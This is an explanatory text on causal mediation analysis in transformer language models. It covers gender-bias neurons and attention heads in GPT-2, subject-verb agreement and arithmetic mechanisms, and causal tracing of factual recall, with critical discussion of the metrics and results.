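Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 22.4% to "she" as the next word and 3.1% to "he". Vig and colleagues define the outcome, Y, as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. Here Y is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. A value of 1 would mean that the two pronouns are equally likely.

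The treatment replaces the profession with an explicitly gendered word that goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", and Y rises to about 13.1.

In the notation used so far, the original sentence is the baseline (0) and the altered sentence is the treatment (1). The effects are proportional changes instead of differences, because Y varies widely from one sentence to another:

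total effect = Y(1, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1

direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1

indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1

For the "nurse" sentence, the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Running the "nurse" sentence with one neuron set to its value from the "man" sentence gives the indirect effect through that neuron. Running the "man" sentence with the neuron held at its value from the "nurse" sentence gives the direct effect. Both are "pure" effects because each is measured relative to the original sentence. Vig and colleagues then average each effect over all the sentences.

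A total effect of 92.6 reflects both stereotyping and the model's correct matching of pronouns to words like "man". A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would have no stereotype about nurses, but if its ratio after "man" were still 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. Vig and colleagues checked their sentence templates by inserting "man" and "woman", and found that the matching pronoun was on average 21.9 times as likely as the other after "man" and 17.2 times as likely after "woman". With those ratios, a model with no stereotypes about professions would have an average total effect of roughly 16 to 21.

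### Two kinds of mediator, three sets of sentences

The nurse sentence belongs to the Professions dataset, which combines 17 templates, such as "The [profession] said that" and "The [profession] cried because", with 169 professions to give 2,873 sentences. Vig and colleagues kept only professions that GPT-2 represents as a single token. They used this dataset to study neurons, meaning the individual numbers in each layer's output vector, not the numbers inside an MLP. They counted the word embeddings as layer 0 and replaced neurons only at the position of the profession word.

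To study attention heads, they adapted two existing collections of sentences about pronouns, Winobias and Winogender. One Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. Y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the treatment changes "she" to "he". Unlike in the Professions dataset, the total effect would be zero if the pronoun didn't affect the relative probability of the two continuations.

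The mediator in these experiments is a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence, not the head's output. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so changing the last word doesn't affect the activations at earlier positions. Inserting the weights from the "he" sentence therefore changes how much the head draws from each earlier word, while the information at those positions stays the same.

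The table gives the total effects for an untrained model and five trained versions of GPT-2, including a small "distilled" one. The last column is the sum of the indirect effects of patching each neuron separately.

| Version of GPT-2 | Parameters (millions) | Winobias | Winogender | Professions | Professions, single-neuron effects summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untrained | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | not reported |
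| Distilled | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| Small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.9 | 3.5 |
| Large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

Vig and colleagues conclude from the untrained model's low scores that training causes the bias. This is surely right, though on the Professions dataset training also raises the score by teaching the model to associate "man" with "he". They also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The Winobias results support this, and the Winogender results mostly do, but on the Professions dataset the smallest model scores higher than every other version except XL.

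The effects reflect real stereotypes to some extent. People had rated how strongly they associated each profession with men or women, and these ratings correlated with the logarithm of the total effect, with a coefficient between 0.35 and 0.45 depending on the model.

### Ten heads out of 144

In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers have much larger indirect effects on Winobias than the rest. To see how many heads are needed to reproduce the full effect, Vig and colleagues patched growing groups of heads, chosen either by ranking heads by their individual effects or by repeatedly adding the head that most increased the group's effect. With the second, "greedy" method, patching ten heads was enough to match the effect of patching all 144, and the first six chosen came from layers 4 and 5. An untrained model did not show this pattern.

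Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect when added to the group, so the effect of the ten heads matches a total in which some contributions cancel others.

The three heads with the largest effects attend to different parts of the sentence. In the nurse-and-farmer sentence, head 10 in layer 5 attends to the person who fits the stereotype, head 8 in the same layer to the words after that person, and head 6 in layer 4 to the other person. Vig had earlier linked head 10 in layer 5 to working out what pronouns refer to, from its attention patterns alone.

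The effect is also concentrated in a few neurons. Patching about 4% of them, or roughly 400 in GPT-2 small, has the same effect as patching them all, and 57% of those 400 are in the word embeddings or the first layer. The embeddings matter partly because of the experiment's design, since replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word and so must reproduce the total effect. In the attention-head experiments, the gender cue is a pronoun that the model must connect to one of two people, which may be why the middle layers matter more there.

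Vig and colleagues also tried a gender-neutral version, replacing the profession with "person" and measuring the probability of "they". The total effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 in the four versions they report figures for, and the effects of individual neurons were spread over all the layers. Of the 100 neurons with the largest effects in GPT-2 small, only about 30 were in the embeddings or the first layer. Vig and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. The test is less clear than the others, because "they" after "The accountant said that" may refer to another group of people.

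### Why neurons compound and heads nearly add up

Patching all the neurons in GPT-2 small together has an effect of 112.3, but the single-neuron effects add up to only 4.0. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects differs from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically, while heads work mostly independently and capture different aspects of the bias.

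Much of this contrast could come from measuring effects as ratios. If ten changes each multiply Y by 1.6, each has an effect of 0.6 and the effects sum to 6. Made together, the changes multiply Y by 1.6 ten times, which gives an effect of about 109, even though none of them strengthens another. If each change multiplies Y by only 1.02, the sum is 0.20 and the joint effect is 0.22, so the changes look almost additive. The total effects on Winobias are small enough that the heads would look additive even if their effects multiplied.

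A rough calculation suggests how much of the neurons' synergy this could explain. Many tiny proportional effects that sum to 4.0 would compound to about e^4.0 − 1, or 54, which is nearly half of the actual 112.3. The same calculation gives about 7 for GPT-2 large, far below the actual 96.9, and about 900 for the distilled model, far above the actual 130.9. The effects are averages over very different sentences, so an exact match is unlikely, but compounding alone clearly doesn't account for the results.

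Some of the rest probably comes from real interaction. A single neuron is one number out of 768, and changing it barely alters the vector that later layers receive. If the difference between "nurse" and "man" is spread over many of these numbers, the nonlinear functions in later layers may respond only when enough of the numbers change together. Neurons in different layers also carry overlapping information, because the residual stream carries values forward. Vig and colleagues found that neurons at the same position in successive layers often had similar effects, so the sum may count some information more than once.

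Taking the logarithm of Y would remove the compounding, because effects that multiply Y add on a log scale. For "he" and "she", the logarithm of Y is the logit difference, and the change from "nurse" to "man" is about 4.6 on that scale.

### When direct and indirect effects add up

For each of the top ten heads in GPT-2 small, the direct and indirect effects on Winobias add up to roughly the total effect. The same is true when all the heads are patched at once, in every version of GPT-2. The conference paper calls this surprising for a nonlinear network, but only the longer version of the paper explains it.

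Vig and colleagues were adding the two pure effects, which give the total effect only if the total and pure indirect effects are equal:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

This is the *no-interaction condition*. The left side is the effect of changing the head's attention weights when the pronoun is "he", and the right side is the effect of the same change when the pronoun is "she". When the two are equal, the mediated interaction is zero. Dividing by Y(0, M(0)) and averaging over the sentences doesn't change this, so the proportional effects add up too.

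Transformers don't necessarily satisfy the condition, so Vig and colleagues tested it. They computed both sides for every head and every Winobias example, divided them by Y(0, M(0)), and fitted a line. The slope was 1.04 and the intercept was 0.00, so the two indirect effects are nearly equal on average. But the line explains only 78% of the variation, so they can differ for particular heads and sentences.

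For neurons, the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect, but this is uninformative. Setting every neuron at the profession's position to its "man" value removes all information about "nurse", so the joint indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero.

The result for heads depends partly on the choice of sentences. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute it to prompts that differ by a single pronoun. When they measured heads on this study's gender bias task in 2026, the two indirect effects ranked the heads noticeably differently, with a rank correlation of 0.60. The result also depends partly on the effects on Winobias being small. If a head multiplies Y by 1.05 and everything else multiplies it by 1.19, the total effect is 0.25 and the separate effects add up to 0.24. With factors of 5 and 20, the total effect would be 99, but the separate effects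 would add up to only 23.

### Every counterfactual can be run

Vig and colleagues argue that they can identify causal effects in a language model because they can observe the outcome for the same sentence under any intervention. They therefore compute each effect directly, without the assumptions about confounding that Cho and Sohn had to make about CPR.

In the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper (2020), one referee objected that the submission didn't state the assumptions behind mediation analysis, including consistency and the absence of unmeasured confounding. The referee also suspected that residual connections, which carry information around a component, might introduce such confounding, but recommended acceptance after reading the authors' reply.

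Vig and colleagues are right that they can compute the effects. The experimenter chooses both the prompt and the mediator's value, so no hidden factor can influence either choice, and Y(0, M(1)) is the result of a run of the model. The referee's worry about residual connections is better understood as a question about what that run measures, and being able to compute the number doesn't answer it.

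### How far the results reach

Averages of ratios are sensitive to extreme values. If the effect is 2 in one sentence and 400 in another, the average of 201 is far from both. This matters most for the Professions dataset, where the ratio of "he" to "she" after "man" ranged from 3.0 to 55.4 depending on the template.

Vig and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with three other measures and found the same broad patterns, but their strength depends on the measure. From the distilled model to XL, the total effect on Winobias grows almost ninefold when measured by ratios. It grows by only about a quarter, from 0.36 to 0.46, when measured by *total variation distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. On Winogender, the effect measured this way does not increase steadily with model size.

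For their main Winobias figures, Vig and colleagues also removed every example with a negative total effect, and then the lowest quarter of the rest. For the distilled model this left 61 of 160 examples, which implies that about half had effects opposite to the expected direction. With all 160 included, its total effect falls from 0.12 to 0.01, and that of GPT-2 small falls from 0.25 to 0.12. The larger models still have larger effects, but the filtered figures overstate the models' bias on a typical sentence.

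Another result may be mislabelled. The longer version reports much larger effects for stereotypically female professions than for male ones (129 versus 15 in GPT-2 small) and suggests that society sees women's professions more narrowly. For most of the models, the overall averages match these figures only if about 82% of the examples belong in the "female" column, but about 82% of the stereotyped professions on the list are male. The column labels may be swapped, or "female" may refer to the word that replaced the profession.

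The results were similar in two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, where a few heads again had most of the effect on Winobias. They were mixed for *masked* models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides. These models have no single natural way to score a continuation of several words, so Vig and colleagues tried six. In the large version of BERT, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method and spread out under another, and the total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 across the scoring methods.

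They report that larger versions of these models generally have larger total effects. Most of the Winobias scores fit this pattern, but the Professions scores show the opposite, with the effect falling from 29.6 in the base version of RoBERTa to 1.8 in the large version.

The test sentences cover a narrow range. All are in English, most of the tests allow only two genders, and the Professions sentences follow a few simple patterns. A NeurIPS referee pointed out that verbs such as "cried" and "drove" may have gender associations of their own, which the study doesn't separate from those of the professions. The conference paper warns that the findings may not hold for other languages and could mislead researchers who study those languages.

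### Using the method to judge debiasing

Vig and colleagues suggested that mediation analysis could help researchers assess attempts to remove bias and decide where in a network to intervene. Jeoung and Diesner (2022) took up the first idea in *What Changed?*, where they trained GPT-2 small further in two ways meant to reduce bias. One used text with gendered words swapped, so that "her most significant work" also appeared as "his most significant work". The other used stronger *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The total effect on sentences about professions fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with the swapped text and to 1.86 with dropout. The neurons whose indirect effects changed most were in the embeddings and the first layer.

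Only the direction of these changes is informative. The starting value is far below the 112.3 that Vig and colleagues found for the same model, although Jeoung and Diesner used only four templates. Their figures for male and female professions, 3.96 and 30.2, are both higher than their overall figure, so the overall figure can't be an ordinary average of the two.

Other tests of bias gave different results. GPT-2 did slightly worse after dropout on a test that compares stereotyped sentences with their opposites. On another test, which measures associations between names and topics such as career and family, several bias scores rose after both treatments.

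Jeoung and Diesner also trained the model to detect toxic comments, after which the total effect fell to 0.12. They interpret this as a reduction in bias, but Vig and colleagues found the same value for an untrained network, so the new training may instead have damaged the model's ability to predict "he" after "man". Researchers could check this by reporting the ratios for "man" and "woman" separately.

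Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, used mediation analysis to select ten heads in GPT-2 small, then retrained only those heads on text chosen to reduce bias. They compared this selection with two others, one from an automated search for the connections that matter to the model's behaviour and one from a method that learns which heads to replace as a group. Five heads appeared in all three selections. Retraining a few selected components reduced bias with less harm to the model's general language ability than retraining the whole network.

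Most of the selected heads were in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues think the difference comes from the dataset, because they used sentences about professions instead of Winobias. In their sentences, late heads may carry gender information from the profession to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the pronoun. They also replaced each head's whole output instead of its attention weights, which could account for some of the difference. Which heads a study identifies as responsible for gender bias depends on the task and the kind of patch.

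Researchers still use the approach. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the ratio from Vig and colleagues in an example about tracing several components at once. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar analysis to models that process images, reversing the gender cues in a picture and measuring how each layer affects the answer to a question about the person's occupation. It calculates the direct effect by subtracting the indirect effect from the total effect, so the direct effect includes any interaction that the indirect effect misses. It also cautions that the method measures sensitivity to replaced activations and doesn't identify natural causal pathways.

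Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, studied racial bias in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The model estimated a child's risk of a urinary tract infection in one task and predicted whether a defendant would reoffend in the other. They tried to reduce race's influence by *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to one layer's activations. The total effect of race fell in seven of eight tests, including some in which the vector came from the other task. The largest reduction, 0.154 on the infection data, came with a 5.5-point loss of accuracy.

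Most of the reduction was in the direct effect, while the indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly in several tests. Anderson and colleagues conclude that steering acted mainly on the direct influence of race, not on its influence through correlated features such as a defendant's number of earlier offences. Their formulas don't support this, because they use the layer's activation as the mediator. A "direct" effect is therefore one that bypasses the layer, and both race and the features correlated with it can affect the prediction through the layer or around it. To separate the two influences, they would have to make the correlated features the mediator and change race in the input while holding those features fixed.

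## Grammar and arithmetic: the same design on other behaviours

Vig and colleagues studied a behaviour with no correct answer, so their total effect mixed stereotypes with the proper use of "he" after "man". Grammar and arithmetic are simpler because a researcher knows in advance how a good model's prediction should change with the prompt. For example, English requires "the authors write", and 11 plus 7 is 18. Two studies applied the design to grammar and arithmetic in models that are now old, and later work has repeated parts of both.

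### One author, several authors

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, changed the subject of a sentence from singular to plural or vice versa. The original sentence is the baseline (0) and the changed sentence is the treatment (1). The outcome, Y, is the probability of the verb form that is wrong for the original sentence, divided by the probability of the form that is right for it.

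Suppose a model gives "writes" 40 times the probability of "write" after "The author", and "write" 60 times the probability of "writes" after "The authors". Changing "author" to "authors" then raises Y from 1/40 to 60. The total effect, again a proportional change, is 60 × 40 − 1 = 2,399. Starting from "authors" gives the same product, so the total effect doesn't depend on which sentence is the baseline.

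The study covered five sizes of GPT-2 and two other models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, with 300 prompts for each sentence structure. The table shows the results for GPT-2.

| Structure | Example, ending in the tested verb | Total effect | Effects of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | 1,000 to 5,000 | Rise up to the last layers |
| Inside a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | 1,000 to 5,000 | Rise up to the last layers |
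| After one or two adverbs | The kids gently admire | Higher | Peak in the first and upper-middle layers |
| After a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | Lower | Peak in the first and upper-middle layers |
| After a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | Lower | Peak in the first and upper-middle layers |

Total effects were close to zero in models with random weights. They did not grow steadily with model size, although larger models choose the correct verb form more often. This is possible because accuracy counts only how often the correct form is more likely, while the total effect measures how much more likely it is. Adverbs probably raise the effect because they signal that a verb is coming. They made both verb forms more likely, but the correct form gained more.

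GPT-2 Medium always preferred the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the plural verb, which has no ending in English, may be the model's default. Later results from other models suggest the opposite. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, removed "plural" features from the activations at plural subjects, and the small model Pythia-70M switched to singular verbs. The corresponding "singular" features had less control over the verb. If a plural subject produces a signal and a singular one mostly produces none, the singular verb is the default, and the preference after plurals is stronger because the signal actively drives it.

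### Two mechanisms, or two positions?

Finlayson and colleagues measured the pure indirect effect of each neuron and averaged the top 5% of effects in each layer. A single adverb between subject and verb changed the pattern across layers. They concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement, one of which works only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

A simpler explanation may be the position of the patched neurons. In the gender study, they were at the changed word. If the same is true here, then in "The athlete confuses" the model predicts the verb at the patched position, so even a neuron in the last layer can affect the prediction. In "The kids gently admire", the model predicts the verb one word later, at "gently". A change at "kids" can reach that position only through attention, so a change made after the last attention layer cannot affect the prediction.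 The effect would then have to fall to zero at the top of the network, as it did, even if the model handled both sentences in the same way. XLNet also fits this explanation, because it predicts each word at a separate placeholder position and its effects approached zero in the last layer for every structure.

Results from masked models suggest that position may not explain the whole difference. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the experiment in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They found two patterns in every language, including in BERT-style models, which also predict at a separate position.

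Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, provide more direct evidence, though they don't discuss the two-mechanism claim. In Pythia-1b, they reduced most of agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head, chosen partly by hand. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plurals, the head carries the number to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there adjust the verb forms. For sentences like "The guard near the doctors", patching this circuit from the opposite-number sentence produced 83% of the full change in the model's preference, measured in log probabilities. It produced 78% for simple sentences, so the same components account for most of the change with or without intervening words.

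But the activations are not fully interchangeable. When Yao and colleagues took them from a simple sentence and inserted them into one with a prepositional phrase, the figure fell to 59%. It fell to 42% when they added an adverb just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". They suggest that the last eight neurons may be specific to predictions that follow a noun phrase. This supports a shared route with some specialised parts more than two separate mechanisms.

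The result also revises Finlayson and colleagues' finding that attention heads in GPT-2 small had no consistent effects and that the effects of all the heads summed to roughly zero. In Pythia-1b, a single head accounts for 68% of the change. The two studies used different models and may also have used different mediators. Yao and colleagues replaced the head's output, whereas Finlayson and colleagues may have followed the gender study and replaced attention weights. If so, they would have missed a head that attends to the subject whether it is singular or plural and copies its number.

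### Do different sentences use the same neurons?

To test whether similar structures share neurons, Finlayson and colleagues took the top 5% of neurons in each layer for each structure and counted how many each pair of structures had in common. Two random lists would share about 5%. They compared the overlaps with a grid of expected similarities, based on features such as the distance between subject and verb and the presence of a relative clause. In GPT-2 Medium, the overlaps in layer 21 of 24 looked much like the grid, with similar structures sharing more neurons.

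This evidence is suggestive but weak. Finlayson and colleagues showed the layer that matched best, and had doubled the weight of distance in the grid because the first version seemed less like human intuition. XLNet had the most uniform pattern across layers, which suggests a single mechanism, but it shared fewer neurons between structures than the other models.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether "agreement neurons" simply track common word pairs by also measuring neurons' effects on pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer". The agreement structures shared many of their 30 strongest neurons with each other and almost none with the word pairs. This rules out the possibility that the neurons handle frequent pairs in general, but a neuron could still have learned the narrower regularity that nouns ending in "s" precede verbs that don't.

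Newer models also show sharing when studied with a different method. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) took seven models and selected in each the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Subject-verb, determiner-noun ("these books") and pronoun agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other, but only 6% to 8% with other kinds of grammar. Switching off the units for a given rule lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units.

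Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched the outputs of attention heads on prompts in 29 languages and found that some of the same heads matter across languages with verb endings. They explicitly prompted for a conjugation, so the heads may matter more for that task than for ordinary sentences.

Following a proposal by Finlayson and colleagues, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) extended the method to two other kinds of grammar in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. They found a few shared heads for sentences in which a word such as "who" stands for an object missing later in the sentence, but no common mechanism for words such as "any", which need a negation, a question or a similar context. Because patching does not always find a shared mechanism, its positive results are more informative.

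### Changing the numbers but keeping the answer

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) asked models questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" They worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and used six wordings for each of the four basic operations. Testing every neuron in a model this large was impractical, so each mediator was the whole output of one layer's MLP, or the combined output of that layer's attention heads, at one token position.

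In each pair of questions, Stolfo and colleagues patched activations one at a time from the first, whose answer is r, into the second, whose answer is r′. The second question is the baseline. With P for probabilities before the patch and P* for those after it, they define

indirect effect = ½ × [(P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′)].

If a patch raises the probability of r from 1% to 3% and lowers that of r′ from 50% to 25%, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5.

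The effects appeared in three places:

- the first layer's MLP at the two numbers, where a patch does nearly the same as changing the numbers themselves
- attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token
- MLPs around layer 20, also at the last token

Stolfo and colleagues infer that attention moves information about the numbers to the end of the question, where the late MLPs produce the answer. They found similar results when they changed the operation but kept the numbers the same.

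To separate the effect of changing the numbers from the effect of changing the answer, they then used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that represents only the answer should have the same value for both questions, so patching it should have no effect. The early MLPs and the attention layers kept their effects, while the late MLPs lost most of theirs. In GPT-J, the MLPs in the second half of the network at the last token had accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect, measured as the sum of log(effect + 1). With the answer fixed, their share fell to 4.4%. Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA trained on arithmetic showed similar drops.

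Part of this drop comes from the formula. When r and r′ are the same number, it simplifies to (P* − P)² / (2PP*), which squares the change. A patch that doubles the answer's probability scores 0.25, but one that raises it by 10% scores only about 0.005, so moderate effects look tiny next to large ones. Stolfo and colleagues report the same conclusions with log probabilities, which avoid the squaring, but they give the shares only for the original formula. Squaring can't change which layer ranks first, so it doesn't explain their finding that the strongest late MLPs were in layers 19 and 20 when the answer changed and in layers 14 to 18 when it didn't.

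A small effect when the answer is held fixed is also ambiguous. If a component carried both numbers in full, patching it would turn 25 + 7 into 14 + 18, and the answer would still be 32. The test detects operand information only when a patch transfers part of it, for example by producing 14 + 7.

### Is the pattern specific to arithmetic?

Stolfo and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other tasks. In one, the model has to repeat a number from the prompt, as in "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?", and the prompts in a pair differ in the item asked about. In the other, the model has to supply a fact, such as the country whose capital is Paris. The late MLPs' share was 40.2% for arithmetic, 8.7% for repeating numbers and 4.2% for facts. Because these are shares, a large effect at an early site can make the late MLPs' effect look small, and in the factual task the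 early MLPs at the subject did have a very large effect.

A comparison of individual neurons in layer 19 doesn't have this weakness. Stolfo and colleagues listed the 400 neurons, out of 4,096, with the largest effects on each task. Sums written in digits and in words shared 50% of their top neurons, arithmetic and number repetition shared 22% to 23%, and arithmetic and facts shared 9% to 10%, the overlap expected by chance. So the late MLPs do something for arithmetic that they don't do for every task with a numerical answer.

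Later studies found the same location and added detail about the computation. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed connections from Llama-3-8B until its arithmetic failed. For sums of three numbers, the model did not need tokens to carry information about each other in roughly the first half of the network. Transferring information to the last token in layers 15 and 16 of 32 was then enough. With everything else blocked, the model still solved 99.5% of the sums it had solved before, but only 71% of two-number multiplications. This transfer is much shorter than the one in GPT-J, where the study found that the reduced network worked less well.

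The late MLPs may not use a single procedure. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Nikankin and others that the answer comes from a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a particular arithmetic pattern. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) reports that Naganna and others found such neurons shared across problems written as symbols, words and Python code in three Llama-3 models. They copied the neurons' values from a run that solved a problem into one that had failed. When both runs had the same numbers and operation, this corrected over 97% of additions and subtractions. But the successful run already contained the answer, so this result alone can't show whether the neurons compute it or only carry it.

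### What each contrast isolates

| | Agreement | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0) | A sentence with a singular or plural subject | A question with one pair of numbers |
| Treatment (1) | The same sentence with the subject's number changed | The same question with other numbers, or with another operation |
| Mediator | One neuron | One layer's MLP or attention output at one position |
| Outcome | Ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities | Relative changes in the probabilities of the two answers |

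The agreement contrast isolates the subject's number from the rest of the sentence, including any other noun. But changing the subject's number also changes the correct verb, so the contrast can't distinguish a neuron that records "plural subject" from one that promotes "write". The arithmetic study's fixed-answer pairs deal with this kind of problem. A grammatical equivalent would change the subject's number before a past-tense verb such as "wrote", which has the same form for singular and plural.

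Both studies measured only pure indirect effects for their components, so neither shows how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Averaging can also hide this dependence. In the arithmetic study, either question in a randomly drawn pair could equally have been the baseline. On the log-probability scale, if the two questions are swapped, the original pair's total indirect effect becomes the swapped pair's pure indirect effect, so the averages of the two effects over many pairs must agree. The average mediated interaction would therefore be close to zero even if the interaction were large in every pair.

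## Factual recall: how causal tracing works

The studies of gender, grammar and arithmetic compared two ordinary prompts. The best-known study of factual recall, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), instead compared an ordinary prompt with the same prompt after random noise was added to the network's internal representation of the subject's name. Meng, Bau and colleagues then looked for the internal values that could restore the model's answer. They called this method, a form of denoising, *causal tracing*.

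### Three runs on one fact

A model that has learned the Space Needle's location continues the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being in a city's downtown) and an object (Seattle). Causal tracing uses three runs of the model.

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes the prompt as usual. The researchers store every *hidden state*, which is the residual-stream vector at one token position after one layer.
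2. In the *corrupted run*, the model looks up the embeddings of the same tokens. Before the first layer, the researchers add random numbers to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leave the other words alone. The model can still read "is in downtown" but has lost most of its information about what is there, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the *restored run*, the researchers repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one hidden state with its clean value, such as the state at the last token of "Space Needle" after layer 15. The later layers then proceed as usual.

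The outcome is the probability of the correct object, and the two effects are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one state restored) − P(corrupted)

Here the clean prompt is the treatment (1), the noised prompt is the baseline (0), and the hidden state is the mediator. The corrupted run gives Y(0, M(0)) and the restored run gives Y(0, M(1)), so the difference between them is the pure indirect effect.

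The total indirect effect can be much smaller than the pure indirect effect when several states carry the same information. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 60% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 35% when one clean state is restored. The pure indirect effect is 30 points. Suppose also that putting the noised version of this state into the clean run lowers the probability only to 50%, because other states also carry the fact. The total indirect effect is then 10 points. Causal tracing measures the 30-point effect, which shows how much of the answer's probability the state can restore, but not how much would be lost if only that state were corrupted.

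Meng and colleagues mention that they could also have computed the direct effect, which would have given the total indirect effect too, but they found it noisy and uninformative.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, numbered from 0. They used only facts for which the model generated the correct object before any other capitalised word. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, and they repeated each trace with ten noise samples. The correct object's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

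Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so the outputs of ten neighbouring layers of one kind were restored at once to separate the effects of MLPs from those of attention.

| What they restored | Position | Layer | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten layers of MLP output | Last token of the subject | Centred on 17 | 6.6 |
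| Ten layers of attention output | Last token of the subject | Not reported | 1.6 |
| Ten layers of attention output | Last token of the prompt | Centred on 32 | 8.0 |

The figure of 8.7 comes from the main text. In the appendix, restoring the state at layer 15 raises the probability to 15.0%, a gain of only 6.5 points. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the MLPs, so one of the figures may be an error.

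The effects cluster at two sites. The late site is at the end of the prompt in the upper layers, where a large effect is expected because the model is about to predict the next word. Meng and colleagues regard the early site, at the subject's last token in the middle layers, as their discovery. Restoring a single vector there recovers almost half of the total effect, and MLPs contribute about four times as much as attention at this site.

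The effect of restoration would rise and fall somewhat across the layers no matter where the model stored the fact. If the researchers restore only the last token of "Space Needle" in an early layer, later attention can still corrupt it by reading from the noised tokens before it. If they restore it in a very late layer, the last token of the prompt has already read the corrupted version. Restoration must therefore work best somewhere in between. The peak shows in which layers useful information is present at that position, but the model may have retrieved that information earlier or moved it there from another token.

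Some facts don't fit the average pattern. The decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player" for a fact about Windows Media Player, "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. In another example, no group of MLPs at the subject had a decisive effect, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt.

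### Freezing the MLPs

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs use the restored state, which the comparison of MLPs with attention doesn't show. They restored a hidden state at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. This blocked the restored state's normal effect on the outputs of the MLPs above it.

States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. An early state therefore helps only if later MLPs can process it, and by the upper layers that processing is done. When Meng and colleagues froze attention instead, they found no such difference between lower and higher layers.

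They describe the experiment as probing path-specific effects, because it measures the restored state's effect along paths that avoid those MLPs. The earlier definitions fit exactly if the treatment is restoring the state and the mediator is the later MLP outputs at that token. The run with frozen MLPs gives Y(1, M(0)), and its gain over the corrupted run is the pure direct effect of the restored state. Freezing the MLPs reduces Y by Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), which is the total indirect effect through them. So this part of the study measures a total indirect effect, although causal tracing as a whole measures pure indirect effects.

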